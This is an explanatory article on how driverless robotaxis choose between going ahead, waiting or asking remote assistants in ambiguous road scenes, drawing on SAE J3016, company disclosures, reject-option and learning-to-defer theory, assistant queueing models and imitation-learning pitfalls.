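# Training self-driving cars to handle unclear road situations without human help

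## What a driverless car does when the road is unclear

A driverless car uses sensors, computers and software to drive with nobody at the wheel. Most are robotaxis, which passengers order by phone. The right action is usually clear, but when it isn't, the car can go ahead, wait, or request advice from a remote worker. Developers want cars to choose correctly without that help. However, a car may request advice less often only because it takes more risks, and it may then make mistakes that a request would have prevented.

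A road situation is ambiguous when it has two or more plausible interpretations that call for different actions. For example, a truck is stopped in the car's lane on a two-way street with one lane in each direction. It may be waiting for a traffic light that it blocks from the car's view, it may be double-parked while the driver unloads, or it may belong to a road crew, with a worker beyond it letting each direction take turns through the one open lane.

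### From the sensors to the steering

In *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), the law scholars Bryant Walker Smith and Matthew Wansley write that the software is usually built as a set of modules, each with its own job. The most relevant here are perception, prediction and planning. Together with the parts that carry out the motion, these modules make up the driving stack.

Perception finds the truck and measures its position, size and speed, which is zero. These measurements can all be correct without showing whether the truck is queueing or parked. Brake lights, hazard lights, cones or a person at the tailgate are only weak clues, because many drivers unload without their hazard lights on and a large truck hides whatever is in front of it. Prediction then forecasts what each road user will do over the next few seconds. The truck will move forward soon if it is queueing but not if it is parked,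 so the forecast includes both possibilities, and measuring the truck's position more precisely will not rule either out. Planning has to choose a single path that takes both into account.

Crossing the centre line to pass a stopped truck is right if the driver has parked to unload, the oncoming lane is clear, and the car can see far enough ahead to get back in. It is a bad mistake if the truck is at the end of a queue, because the car ends up on the wrong side of the road beside a line of traffic, with no gap to return to. Waiting works for a queue, which will clear by itself, but a delivery may take twenty minutes while traffic builds up behind. Asking a remote person for help makes most sense at road works, where that person can read a makeshift sign or a worker's wave that the software has rarely encountered. But the remote person sees through the car's cameras, so they can't see a traffic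 light that the truck is blocking, and the car still has to wait for their answer.

Some companies replace the modules with one end-to-end model that turns sensor data into driving commands, and others mix the two designs. An end-to-end model has no separate forecast for an engineer to inspect, so although the truck is just as ambiguous, the uncertainty is harder to locate inside the software.

### The standard terms

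The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers and regulators know as J3016. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, quote its main definitions clause by clause:

- An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that can together perform the entire dynamic driving task on a sustained basis. That task is the real-time work of driving: steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to it.
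- The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the system "is specifically designed to function", such as an area, a type of road, certain weather or certain hours.
- A minimal risk condition is "a stable, stopped condition" that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.
- Remote assistance is information or advice that a distant person gives, when some event calls for it, to help a driverless car continue its trip.
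- Remote driving is the real-time performance of some or all of the driving task by a distant person, including steering and braking.

J3016 also grades automation by level. At level 2, the software assists a human driver who constantly supervises it. At level 3, the ADS drives, but a human must take over when it prompts them to. At level 4, the ADS must reach a minimal risk condition itself when the trip cannot continue. Level 5 is the same but with no limit on the operational design domain. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi subsidiary, classifies its system as level 4.

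Companies differ in how much they let remote staff do. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that its staff cannot steer, brake or accelerate a truck. In its reply to the same inquiry, Tesla said it allows remote driving as a last resort. Its staff can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can drive it at up to 10 mph. Smith's *Comparing Robotaxis*, an account of rides taken in early 2025, describes remote drivers in Wuhan, China, who operate Baidu's cars with vehicle-like controls. Waymo rules out remote driving, but it has a tool that would let a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph. The company says nobody has used the tool outside training.

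### How a request for help works

The fullest public accounts of a request are Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) and the company's letter to Markey of February 2026. Suppose the car has stopped behind the truck. Its software sends a request, and a dispatch system matches it with an available assistant certified for that kind of question. Assistants take requests from a shared pool as they come in and do not watch any car between requests.

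The assistant's screen shows live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected. The assistant can also rewind the video, which helps if the car had a better view of the street half a minute earlier. The car and the assistant communicate mainly by question and answer. In Waymo's example, the car encounters oddly arranged cones and asks which lane they are meant to close. For the car behind the truck, the natural question would be whether the truck is parked.

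The assistant can answer by marking a lane as closed and leaving the rest to the car, by requesting that it use a particular lane, or, in the most complex scenes, by drawing a path for it to consider. The car's software checks the advice against current sensor data and can delay or reject it. In one Waymo video, the car waits to take a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it, then follows it once the road is clear.

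While it waits for an answer, the ADS keeps driving or chooses to stay stopped. Waymo writes in its letter that the car resolves the "vast majority" of requests before any answer arrives, as when the truck in the example moves off. It adds that the car may ask for help even when it could confidently proceed. J3016 defines remote assistance more narrowly, as help with situations that the ADS "cannot manage". The number of requests therefore doesn't show how many situations the car couldn't handle by itself.

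Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that a signal takes a median of about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and a centre in the United States, and about 250 milliseconds for centres abroad. Such delays would matter a good deal for remote driving, since a car at 30 mph covers more than three metres in 250 milliseconds, but they matter much less for advice to a car that handles its own braking. The time from request to answer is a more useful measure because it includes the time a person needs to look and think. Waymo says only that this averages "a matter of seconds". Markey had also asked for the worst case, which matters because the slowest answers are the ones that leave a car blocking a street, but Waymo gave no figure for it.

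Waymo says it tests every software release to check that its cars refuse unsafe paths, and the other companies that answered Senator Markey make similar promises. His office considers that an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, casts doubt on those promises. Koopman writes in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?* that a remote operator's mistake in that incident contributed to a robotaxi passing a school bus stop when it should not have. The safeguard is weaker for some kinds of advice because a car can check a suggested path for obstacles but has much less information for checking the answer to a question it could not settle itself.

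The connection may also fail halfway through, when the car is already in the oncoming lane beside the truck. Waymo's cars are supposed to keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Brettin and colleagues see a gap in such arrangements. If road works lie inside the car's operational design domain, it is unclear why the car needs help there. If they lie outside it, the system that must bring the car to safety after a lost connection was not designed for that place. The researchers argue that simply braking in a straight line would not solve the problem, because they found a high probability of a rear-end collision in earlier simulations with a following vehicle.

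They propose allowing remote help, whether assistance or driving, only where the vehicle can still stop safely with no connection at all, if necessary using a separate system built only for that purpose. Car companies would then not have to prove the reliability of a mobile network whose masts and traffic they don't control. The requirement also limits how far remote help can extend the conditions in which a car may drive. The argument is conceptual, and it applies most strongly where a car depends on the remote person to move at all. A Waymo that cannot make sense of road works may be outside its operating domain, while one that asks for a confirmation it didn't need is still inside it.

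### The two errors

A needless request is a stop or call for help in a situation the car would have handled correctly alone, such as a call to an assistant about an obviously parked truck with an empty road beside it. An overconfident error is a wrong action that the car takes without asking because it judged the action safe or correct. Swinging out past a queue is an example.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, specialises in the safety of self-driving cars. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2025) writes that a car that asks for human help more often than necessary requires more staff and can delay trips, while one that fails to ask may do something dangerous. Koopman thinks many robotaxi incidents happen because the car did not detect that it needed to ask. For instance, two companies' cars have driven into freshly poured concrete whose markings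 were too unlike anything in their training data.

Companies still have good reasons to want their cars to ask for help less often. Assistants cost money, and a robotaxi business is profitable only if it needs far less human attention than a taxi business does. Passengers and the drivers behind the car lose time while it waits for an answer. Every request depends on a working mobile network. Requests also come in waves, as they did when a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, so a company that relies on them needs spare staff for its busiest day.

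Developers can set an asking threshold, the estimated chance of error above which the car asks for help instead of going ahead. Raising it reduces needless requests but allows more overconfident errors. To reduce both, the car has to drive better or estimate its chance of error more accurately.

Overconfident errors are harder to detect than requests for help. A company can count requests from its logs, but an overconfident error produces no request and often does no harm, so nobody may notice it. Koopman warns that counting requests works against safety if managers press to bring the number down. Motional, another robotaxi developer, told Markey that unusual static obstacles, a category that includes parked trucks, made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now make up about 6%. The company credits better lane changing and avoidance. That may well be right, but the share would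 also fall if other kinds of request had grown. The figure also doesn't show how often the cars now go round an obstacle when they should have stayed behind it.

### Whether a car that waits for help is driving itself

In its revision of J3016, SAE International (2021) tried to clarify the difference between levels 3 and 4, but Smith thinks the distinction is still incomplete. J3016 lets the minimal risk condition vary with the system and its circumstances. In a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2022), Smith argues that if the condition is whatever stop a given automated driving system can manage, then any system that can stop at all achieves it, and every level 3 system becomes a level 4 system.

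Smith proposes a minimum standard under which a car that cannot continue should stop outside an active travel lane, unless its surroundings or some part of the vehicle other than the automated driving system (ADS) prevent it. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane is good enough because no driver could do better. If a collision with a deer disables the sensors, stopping in the lane may be the best the ADS can do, but the ADS has still failed because a working one would have reached the shoulder. Smith does not treat every such failure as blameworthy, and concedes that it is hard to distinguish an ADS from the rest of the vehicle.

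Smith later applied the idea to cars waiting for an answer. If Waymo's system keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition in the meantime, it is level 4. If it would "simply pause in an active lane of traffic" where a human driver would not, it is arguably level 3. Smith repeated the point in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* after the San Francisco power cut. The test is awkward to apply to the truck. Any driver would stop behind it if it were in a queue, but most would go round it if it were parked, so whether the stop passes depends on the fact that the car could not work out. A company could also object that a car awaiting advice has not given up its trip, and that the minimal risk condition is for trips that cannot or should not continue. California's utilities commission uses the length of the stop instead. According to a Waymo filing, it defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of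 120 seconds or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help.

Koopman's objection is about who makes the decision, wherever the car is. He cites a case in San Francisco in which a remote assistant told a Waymo car that a red light was green. The car entered the junction and had a mishap with a vehicle that had the right of way, but no one was seriously injured. Koopman argues that whoever decides to enter a junction on red is ordinarily the driver, and that remote work that involves moving the vehicle should probably count as driving. *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* suggests that the cars in effect drop to level 2 for tens of seconds while they get help. *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* proposes replacing the choice between "driver" and "assistant" with six roles, including supervisor, decision-maker and responder, each of which can affect safety.

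Waymo replies that its assistants advise its cars but do not control them. They do not monitor cars continuously, and they respond only to requests from the ADS, which determines whether to use their answers. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme and, according to Waymo, confirmed that it follows the industry's guidance on remote assistance. The audit does not settle the argument, because Koopman rejects any reading of that guidance that gives assistants no role in safety. Meeting Smith's minimum demand would not settle it either, because even if a car always left the travel lane before requesting help, a person could still tell it that a red light was green.

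## The theory of when to go ahead, wait or ask

Advice from a remote assistant can lower the risk of an error but not eliminate it, because assistants also make mistakes. Whether a car should ask depends on how much the advice would lower that risk, how serious the error would be, and how much of a burden the request would be. The simplest version of the theory omits waiting and compares only going ahead with asking.

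### The asking threshold

Let p be the chance that going ahead is wrong, and C the cost of that error. A car that met the same situation many times and always went ahead would lose pC on average each time. Let A be the cost of asking, which covers the assistant's time and the delay to passengers and other traffic. Let h be the chance that the car still goes wrong after help, because the assistant misreads the scene or the car misapplies good advice. Asking then costs A + hC on average, so going ahead is better when

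pC < A + hC

Dividing both sides by C gives

p < h + A/C

The right-hand side is the asking threshold. As an invented example, suppose an error costs $10,000, a request for help costs $5, and the car still goes wrong once in a thousand times after help. The threshold is 0.001 + 0.0005 = 0.0015, so the car should go ahead only if it would be wrong fewer than 15 times in 10,000. Asking costs $15 on average, of which $10 comes from errors made after help. If p is below h, asking makes an error more likely, so the car should not ask, however serious the error would be.

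The car has to estimate p, and the estimate may be too low. Suppose it estimates the risk at 0.001 when the true risk is 0.01. It calculates an expected loss of 10 for going ahead and 15 for asking, so it goes ahead. The true expected loss is 100, which is 85 more than if it had asked. If the true risk were 0.1, the difference would be 985. A needless request adds at most 15 to the loss in this example, so underestimating the risk can do much more harm than overestimating it.

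A car could allow for error in its risk estimate by averaging over the possible risks. If there is a 90% chance that the true risk is 0.001 and a 10% chance that it is 0.01, the average is 0.0019, which is above the threshold, so the car should ask. Even a 6% chance of the higher risk would put the average above the threshold.

Suppose that the assistants are overwhelmed and the car would block a junction while it waited for one, so A rises to 500. Asking then carries a penalty of 510, and the threshold rises to 0.051. At the same true risk of 0.01, going ahead still carries an expected penalty of 100, but it is now the better choice, even though the manoeuvre is exactly as dangerous as before. At that level of risk, going ahead becomes better than asking once A exceeds 90.

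### From Chow's reject option to learning to defer

The rule comes from pattern recognition. In 1970 Chow analysed programs that sort inputs into categories and may decline to answer when unsure. This ability to decline became known as the reject option. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give the general form: the program answers when the expected loss from its best answer is below the loss from rejecting, and rejects when it is above. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) traces the rule back to a 1957 paper by Chow.

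In the simplest case, the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a rejection, and the program answers only if its confidence exceeds 1 − c. The car's rule reduces to this if help always works (h = 0) and c = A/C. With the numbers above, c is 0.0005, so the car needs 99.95% confidence to go ahead. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a penalty for rejection that varies from input to input, just as the penalty for stopping differs between a quiet side street and a tram line.

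*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the program only needs to determine whether its confidence is above the threshold, not the exact probability. If c is 0.2, the threshold is 80%, so confidence levels of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. This helps less when a car's risk threshold is 0.0015, because the car must still distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from a risk of two in a thousand. Showing with 95% confidence that a risk is below 0.0015 takes about 2,000 comparable cases without an error, and that many are rarely available for unusual road scenes.

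Later research on selective prediction describes such systems by two quantities. Coverage is the share of cases that the system handles itself, and selective risk is the average loss from its errors in those cases. A company can assign a penalty to each request for help, as Chow did. It can also fix a maximum selective risk and seek the highest coverage, or fix a minimum coverage and seek the lowest risk. Franc and colleagues proved that all three approaches lead to the same kind of strategy, a threshold on the expected loss from going ahead. A manager who sets a coverage target therefore also sets the threshold for asking.

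For example, suppose that out of 100 ambiguous scenes, 90 carry an error risk of 0.0005, eight carry 0.005 and two carry 0.05. With the threshold at 0.0015, the car asks for help in ten of them. If the company then requires it to handle 98 alone, its best option is to go ahead in the eight medium-risk scenes too. The average risk in the scenes it handles alone rises from 0.0005 to about 0.0009, which is still below 0.0015, so the fleet's average looks safe. But the expected cost of errors in those eight scenes is 400, whereas asking would have cost 120. The target makes sense only if a request costs at least 40, eight times the assumed cost.

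The strategy also depends on ranking scenes correctly by risk. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) divides the gap between a real system and an ideal one into several sources of error, including poor ranking. If a car went wrong in one scene out of a hundred and assigned a 1% risk to every scene, its estimates would be perfectly calibrated but would not help it decide which scenes needed a request.

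Chow's model ends when the program rejects an input, but a car still has to get past the truck, and its success depends on who helps it. Learning to defer, which *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits to Madras and colleagues, includes the human expert's decisions in the loss that the system learns to minimise. The system should then hand over the cases where a person would do enough better to justify asking, which may not be the cases that are hardest for the system.

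In the car's rule, this means that h varies from scene to scene. For example, two scenes can have the same p of 0.01. In the first, a road worker is waving traffic through, and help lowers the risk to 0.001, so the expected loss is 15 for asking and 100 for going ahead. In the second, a truck hides a traffic light from both the car and the assistant. If help lowers the risk only to 0.009, the expected loss for asking is 95, so asking is barely worthwhile and would not be with a slightly longer delay. A single asking threshold for all scenes would not account for this difference.

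*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) describes newer variants. In "learning to ask", the model receives a person's feedback but still makes the prediction itself. This is closer to remote assistance, where h has to measure the errors of the car and the assistant together. The paper's own method also selects extra information for the expert, because the same information can be more useful to one expert than to another. These systems are harder to train than Chow's rule suggests. Developers have to optimise a substitute for the true objective, and some substitutes fit the data poorly despite their theoretical guarantees.

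### Waiting, and looking again

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes how a program can choose between acting, asking and doing nothing. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and could open the calendar, ask whether the user wanted it, or do nothing. Horvitz plotted the expected benefit of each option as a straight line against the probability that the user wanted the calendar. The lines cross at two thresholds. Below the lower one the program does nothing, above the upper one it acts, and in between it asks. The thresholds depend on the circumstances. For example, opening an unwanted calendar does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the upper threshold should then be higher.

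The same method works for a car behind a stopped truck that is either queueing or parked. Suppose that each minute spent blocking the lane costs 10, so that a 30-second answer accounts for the 5 assumed earlier. If the truck is parked for a twenty-minute delivery, waiting behind it costs 200. If it is in a queue, waiting costs nothing extra, because the car would have had to queue anyway. The average costs are then:

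| Chance that the truck is queueing | Go past | Wait behind it | Ask, normal service | Ask, with a backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 200 | 15 | 510 |
| 1% | 100 | 198 | 15 | 510 |
| 3% | 300 | 194 | 15 | 510 |
| 95% | 9,500 | 10 | 15 | 510 |

With normal service, the car should pass if the chance of a queue is below 0.15%, wait if it is above 92.5%, and ask in between. With the backlog, it should never ask, but pass if the chance is below about 2% and wait otherwise. The two-option rule gave a threshold of 5.1% for the same backlog, so at a 3% chance it would send the car into the oncoming lane when waiting would be better. Overloaded assistants therefore justify passing only when waiting also has serious drawbacks.

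Waiting may also show whether a stopped truck is queueing, since a queueing truck eventually moves. In decision theory, the value of information is how much an observation lowers the expected loss of the best choice. This value is zero if nothing the car could see would change what it does.

Suppose the chance of a queue is 1%. The car can edge towards the centre line without crossing it, which carries a penalty of 1 for lost time and would reveal a queue nine times out of ten if there were one. If the car sees a queue, it waits. If it sees none, the remaining chance of a queue is about 0.1%, which is below the threshold, so it passes. The average penalty is 11, made up of 1 for the manoeuvre and 10 for the queues it misses. Asking carries a penalty of 15, so looking first is better. If the manoeuvre revealed only eight queues out of ten, the remaining chance after seeing none would be 0.2%,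 so the car would still have to ask and would have done better to ask at once. This assumes that edging out is safe.

Planning researchers model such choices as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) lists its parts: the possible states of the world, the actions, the chance that each action leads to each new state, the rewards, the possible observations and their probabilities, and a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The planner holds a belief, which is a probability for each state, and updates it after every observation. It needs no special rule for gathering information, because it can choose to edge forward when what it observes will better inform a later choice.

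The method requires a lot of computation. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022), a survey, finds that it suits situations with hidden road users and uncertain intentions, but that many driving systems apply it only to one subtask. One system made the computation manageable by assuming that every vehicle follows one of a few known policies and that neither its motion nor the observations involve chance, but these assumptions fit poorly at road works.

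A car can also ask for help and keep watching while it waits for the answer. Waymo's cars resolve most questions before an assistant replies, which suggests that a few more seconds of watching are often more useful than the advice. The requests may still have been justified, because the car could not know in advance which questions it would resolve on its own.

The table leaves out some of the harm that waiting can cause. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a study of how cars leave a minimal risk condition, observes that planning often ends once the car stops, even though it may have stopped somewhere unsafe and a decision is still pending. It suggests that a system should stay out of places where it could not stop at an acceptable risk, even if it could drive there. Stops can also burden other people. In many of the incidents reviewed in *When Stopping Fails* (2026), police or fire crews had to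 contact remote assistance or switch off the self-driving system by hand. The example's penalty of 10 per minute of waiting does not account for a stopped car that delays a fire engine.

### Sharing a pool of assistants

How long a car waits for help depends on how many other cars are asking. Waymo had about 3,000 cars and 70 assistants on duty in February 2026. If every car is on the road and asks once every 30 minutes, 100 requests arrive per minute. At 30 seconds per answer, 50 assistants are busy on average.

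Only the numbers of cars and assistants are real, because Waymo has not published how often its cars ask for help or exactly how long an answer takes. The invented request rate is roughly in line with a published figure for another company. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week, or about eight miles per car per hour, day and night, so a request every 30 minutes would mean one every four miles. Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024), in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, cite one remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles for Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed. Waymo's true rate is probably lower, since the company reports large reductions.

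Requests come at irregular intervals, so some will find all 70 assistants busy. Call centres estimate the share that must wait with the Erlang C formula, which Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies to remote operators. If N is the number of assistants and a is the average number busy, the share is

X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᴺ⁻¹/(N−1)! + X), where X = (aᴺ/N!) × N/(N − a)

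With N = 70 and a = 50, about one request in 200 has to wait, and those requests wait 1.5 seconds on average. If each assistant instead looked after a fixed group of 43 cars, 71% of requests would have to wait, although the workload would be the same. This advantage of a shared pool disappears quickly as the pool fills up. If requests rise by 30%, so that 65 assistants are busy on average, about 44% of requests have to wait.

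Hickert and colleagues simulated a day of traffic at 1,097 highway merge points in three Californian counties and found that supervising merging automated cars from a shared remote pool took over 99% fewer people than putting a supervisor in every car. A merging car can't wait for a supervisor, so they used a related formula to calculate the share of cars that would have to merge unsupervised. Like Goodall's, their formula assumes that requests are independent of one another.

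If requests triple to 300 a minute, the 70 assistants can clear only 140, so the backlog at first grows by 160 a minute. Growth slows as more cars wait, because a waiting car doesn't send another request. If each moving car asks every ten minutes and then stays put until it gets an answer, the backlog levels off with about 1,600 cars stuck, more than half the fleet. A car that sends a new request then waits more than 11 minutes for an answer.

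At 10 a minute, that delay puts the cost of asking at about 114. At a risk of 0.01, asking stops being worthwhile when the delay reaches nine minutes, about 15 minutes into the surge. The earlier figure of 500 would require a much higher cost per minute, as when a car blocks a junction. The calculation also assumes that every assistant can take every request. Waymo certifies its assistants by type of question, so requests of one type could back up while other assistants were free. Assistants' concentration is also limited, and *Introducing ROADS* (2025) lists the burden of switching between vehicles among the things staffing plans have to consider.

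Most work on learning to defer assumes a fixed penalty for each request for human help. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies social media posts that wait for human reviewers, and finds that fixed thresholds are inefficient. Reviewers fall behind when there are many doubtful posts, and when there are few, they sit idle while the software makes mistakes they could have caught. The paper's rule sends a post to a reviewer only if the expected loss from not reviewing it exceeds the estimated harm from the added delay. A robotaxi fleet that followed such a rule would ask for help more readily at quiet times, such as four in the morning, than at rush hour.

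In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) derived the best rule for a language model that can send doubtful answers to human experts. The model should defer when the expected loss from its own error exceeds the marginal loss from deferring, which includes the extra delay that one more request causes later on. The threshold therefore changes with the backlog. Accounting for the backlog made no difference when the experts cleared each question before the next arrived, but it reduced losses when they fell behind. A car that considered only its own wait would ask too often during a surge, because every request also delays the cars behind it. Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right, which sets h to zero. That assumption fails for cars, and tired assistants may make more mistakes when the line is longest.

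A company can also shorten the queue for human assistance without having its cars take more risks. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi subsidiary, told Senator Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and will call in more staff, move requests to another centre or reduce the number of cars available. Aurora's trucks perform a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers.

The car could also ask for help before it reaches the problem. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) describes a proposal in which the system simulates several ways the scene ahead might develop and sends them to different people, so that an answer is ready when the car gets there. This reduces the delay, but each request becomes a batch of tasks that arrive at once. A centre then needs enough people to handle several large batches close together, and the average workload is a poor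 guide to how many.

### Where the rule can mislead

The rule requires measuring delay and danger in the same unit. Franc and colleagues list this as a weakness of Chow's approach, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) adds that in practice the costs are usually unknown. In the car's case, the costs also fall on different people, since the company pays the assistant, the drivers behind lose time, and a cyclist may be injured. A company that counted only its own expenses would get both A and C wrong.

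How much this matters depends on h. The threshold would be 0.006 if C were 1,000 instead of 10,000, and 0.00105 if C were 100,000. This hundredfold change in C moves the threshold less than sixfold because the threshold can't fall below h. If help never failed, the same change would move it a hundredfold. For serious errors, a good estimate of how often assisted cars go wrong is therefore more useful than a precise value for a crash. Setting a maximum error rate instead avoids the need for a common unit, but someone still has to decide what rate is acceptable.

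The cars in a fleet also share their errors, since they run the same software. If 3,000 cars each have a 1% risk of error and their errors are independent, there will be about 30 errors, and almost always between 15 and 45. If they all misread the same unusual signal in the same way, there is a 99% chance of no errors and a 1% chance of 3,000. The average is 30 either way, so the rule gives the same threshold for both. That is reasonable only if 3,000 simultaneous errors are exactly 3,000 times as bad as one. They are probably worse, because they could block a whole city and occupy all its emergency crews. Shared errors also weaken the evidence from experience, since a thousand cars passing the same cones without trouble are not a thousand independent tests.

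An event that confuses every car also produces a wave of requests. Goodall cites an estimate that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States if each automated car needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment, so an emergency that stopped all of them would overwhelm the national workforce. Goodall's scenario is a government lockdown, but a blackout that darkens traffic lights would also lengthen the wait for an assistant, which raises the asking threshold. The blackout may also raise the true risk of going ahead. If the cars' estimates of p don't reflect that increase, cars following the rule will go ahead just when they are most likely to be wrong.

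The most serious problem is that the model whose judgement is in doubt also estimates p. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is guaranteed to be optimal only if the probabilities are correct, and recommends separate thresholds for different categories when they contain errors. A car could use one threshold for parked vehicles and another for hand signals. This works if earlier cases have revealed a pattern in each category's errors.

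Unfamiliar scenes may have no such pattern. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) constructs cases in which Chow's rule accepts every input when the best policy would reject them all, and others in which it does the reverse. The model divides its confidence among the categories it knows, so one of them may still stand out clearly when the input belongs to none. If wet concrete looked like ordinary road, the model would have high confidence and the car would not ask for help. A later section covers tests of how well driving models recognise such cases.

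Experience doesn't automatically correct the estimate either. In the model used by Saketos and colleagues, the system learns whether its answer was right only if it asks. If a few lucky results push its estimate too high for one kind of case, it stops asking about that kind and never receives the evidence that would correct the estimate. To prevent this, their system acts on the lowest accuracy that is reasonably consistent with the answers received so far. This estimate starts at zero, and the system asks less only as evidence accumulates. When the system's accuracy is clearly above or below the threshold, the extra loss from having to learn that accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of decisions.

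In the short run, though, that caution would be a drawback for a car. By their formula, a system making a million decisions would need about 11,000 correct results in a row at a given confidence level before its cautious estimate of the risk fell below 0.0015. They tested the method on mathematical and medical questions, whose difficulty doesn't change the way driving's does when a city digs up a street. Even without a request, developers can learn from a collision or a blaring horn that something went wrong, but many errors leave no such trace.

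Lykouris and Weng also send some posts to reviewers mainly to learn from the reviews, with at most one such post in the queue at a time. For a robotaxi company, this would mean having the car occasionally ask about scenes it would probably handle correctly alone. Most of these requests would be unnecessary, but the answers would help show whether the car's confidence was justified.

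## Learning from recorded driving, and tests on recorded scenes

Most driving models first learn from recordings of human drivers. Engineers train the model to reproduce what the driver did in each recorded scene, a method called imitation learning. It works well for ordinary driving, which fleets record in huge quantities, but has more trouble with ambiguous situations, which are rare. It also cannot teach a car to ask for help if no driver in the recordings did so.

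### What the training rewards

*EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a research model from Waymo that takes typical inputs: video from cameras around the car, the car's positions over the past few seconds, and a navigation command such as "turn left". It outputs a path as a list of points that the car should reach over the next few seconds. Nobody has to label the training examples by hand, because the recordings already show where the car went.

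Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how far the predicted paths are from the recorded ones. In a simple version, with N scenes and T points per path, it is

L = (1/NT) × Σ (distance between predicted point and recorded point)²

Every scene counts equally in the training loss, so rare scenes have little influence. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6.4 million miles of Waymo's driving logs and found that only about 0.03% contained the rare, difficult scenes they wanted. If the same share of training examples is rare and difficult, and the squared error on them is ten times as large as elsewhere, they contribute about 0.3% of the loss. Halving that error would lower the loss only about as much as a 0.15% improvement in ordinary driving. Scenes in which a flagger waves traffic into the opposite lane are a small fraction even of these, so a model that ignored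 flaggers altogether would have almost the same loss.

Squared distance is also a poor loss for ambiguous scenes. If half the recorded drivers stayed behind a stopped truck and half passed it three metres to the left, the path with the lowest expected loss is the average of the two, 1.5 metres to the left, which could take the car into the truck's rear corner. Many newer models avoid such averages by generating several separate paths.

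### Copying a cue instead of the reason

When a queue moves off at a green light, the car ahead usually moves first. A model trained on recorded driving can therefore predict when the driver will start almost as well from the car ahead as from the light. If it learns to rely on the car ahead, it could follow that car through a red light, or follow a roadworks vehicle into a closed lane.

In *ROADWork Dataset*, Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues (2024) found this problem in a model that predicts paths through road works. The model had learned to use other vehicles as one of its cues and follow them. This often helps, since the vehicle ahead may be steering around the same cones. But in some failures, the model treated the vehicle in front as its goal regardless of the rest of the scene.

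The car's own motion is an even easier cue. A car at a steady 30 mph usually travels about 40 metres in three seconds, whatever the cameras show. Hwang and colleagues compared models on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes. EMMA's average error was 0.32 metres. A small network that used the car's recent motion and no images had an error of 0.35 metres, lower than those of several systems with cameras. A good score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model can interpret a scene.

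The choice of test moment can make this cue stronger or weaker. For scenes that call for a reaction, the labellers in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper on NVIDIA's driving model, usually choose a moment half a second before the driver reacts, so the recorded motion does not yet reveal the decision. Waymo's labellers choose a frame in which the car has already begun to respond. Waymo says this is meant to avoid bias from the motion history, but a model that receives the car's speed and acceleration may then get part of the answer from the initial braking.

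### Finding rare scenes and giving them more weight

Developers can search their logs for scenes that ordinary training neglects. Waymo's software had already labelled the objects, lanes and movements in its recordings. Xu and colleagues wrote search rules for categories such as cyclists, debris and construction, and used Gemini, Google's language model, to search for unusual objects. The construction rules cover closures that change the route, people directing traffic, and abnormal road surfaces. In a trial on 6,391,012 miles, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers then kept about 30% of those, or roughly 2,000 miles.

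This kind of search finds mainly what engineers thought to describe, and it depends on software that can recognise the objects. Ghosh and colleagues classed an image as showing road works if it contained at least three relevant objects, of at least two kinds, that covered at least a tenth of the picture. On one large public collection, a general-purpose detector picked out 32 images this way, and about half of them did show road works. A detector trained on road works picked out 411, of which 85% were correct.

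The next step is to increase the weight of the rare scenes in the loss, or to show them to the model more often. If they make up 0.03% of the examples and have the same average error as the rest, each needs about 370 times the normal weight for them to contribute a tenth of the loss together. NVIDIA takes a milder approach and balances the number of clips from each type of scenario. A model trained hundreds of times on the same flagger may memorise the street. Hwang and colleagues found that EMMA overfitted quickly on smaller datasets, improving on the training examples but getting worse on new ones. A more varied set of flagger recordings would help more than extra weight on a few.

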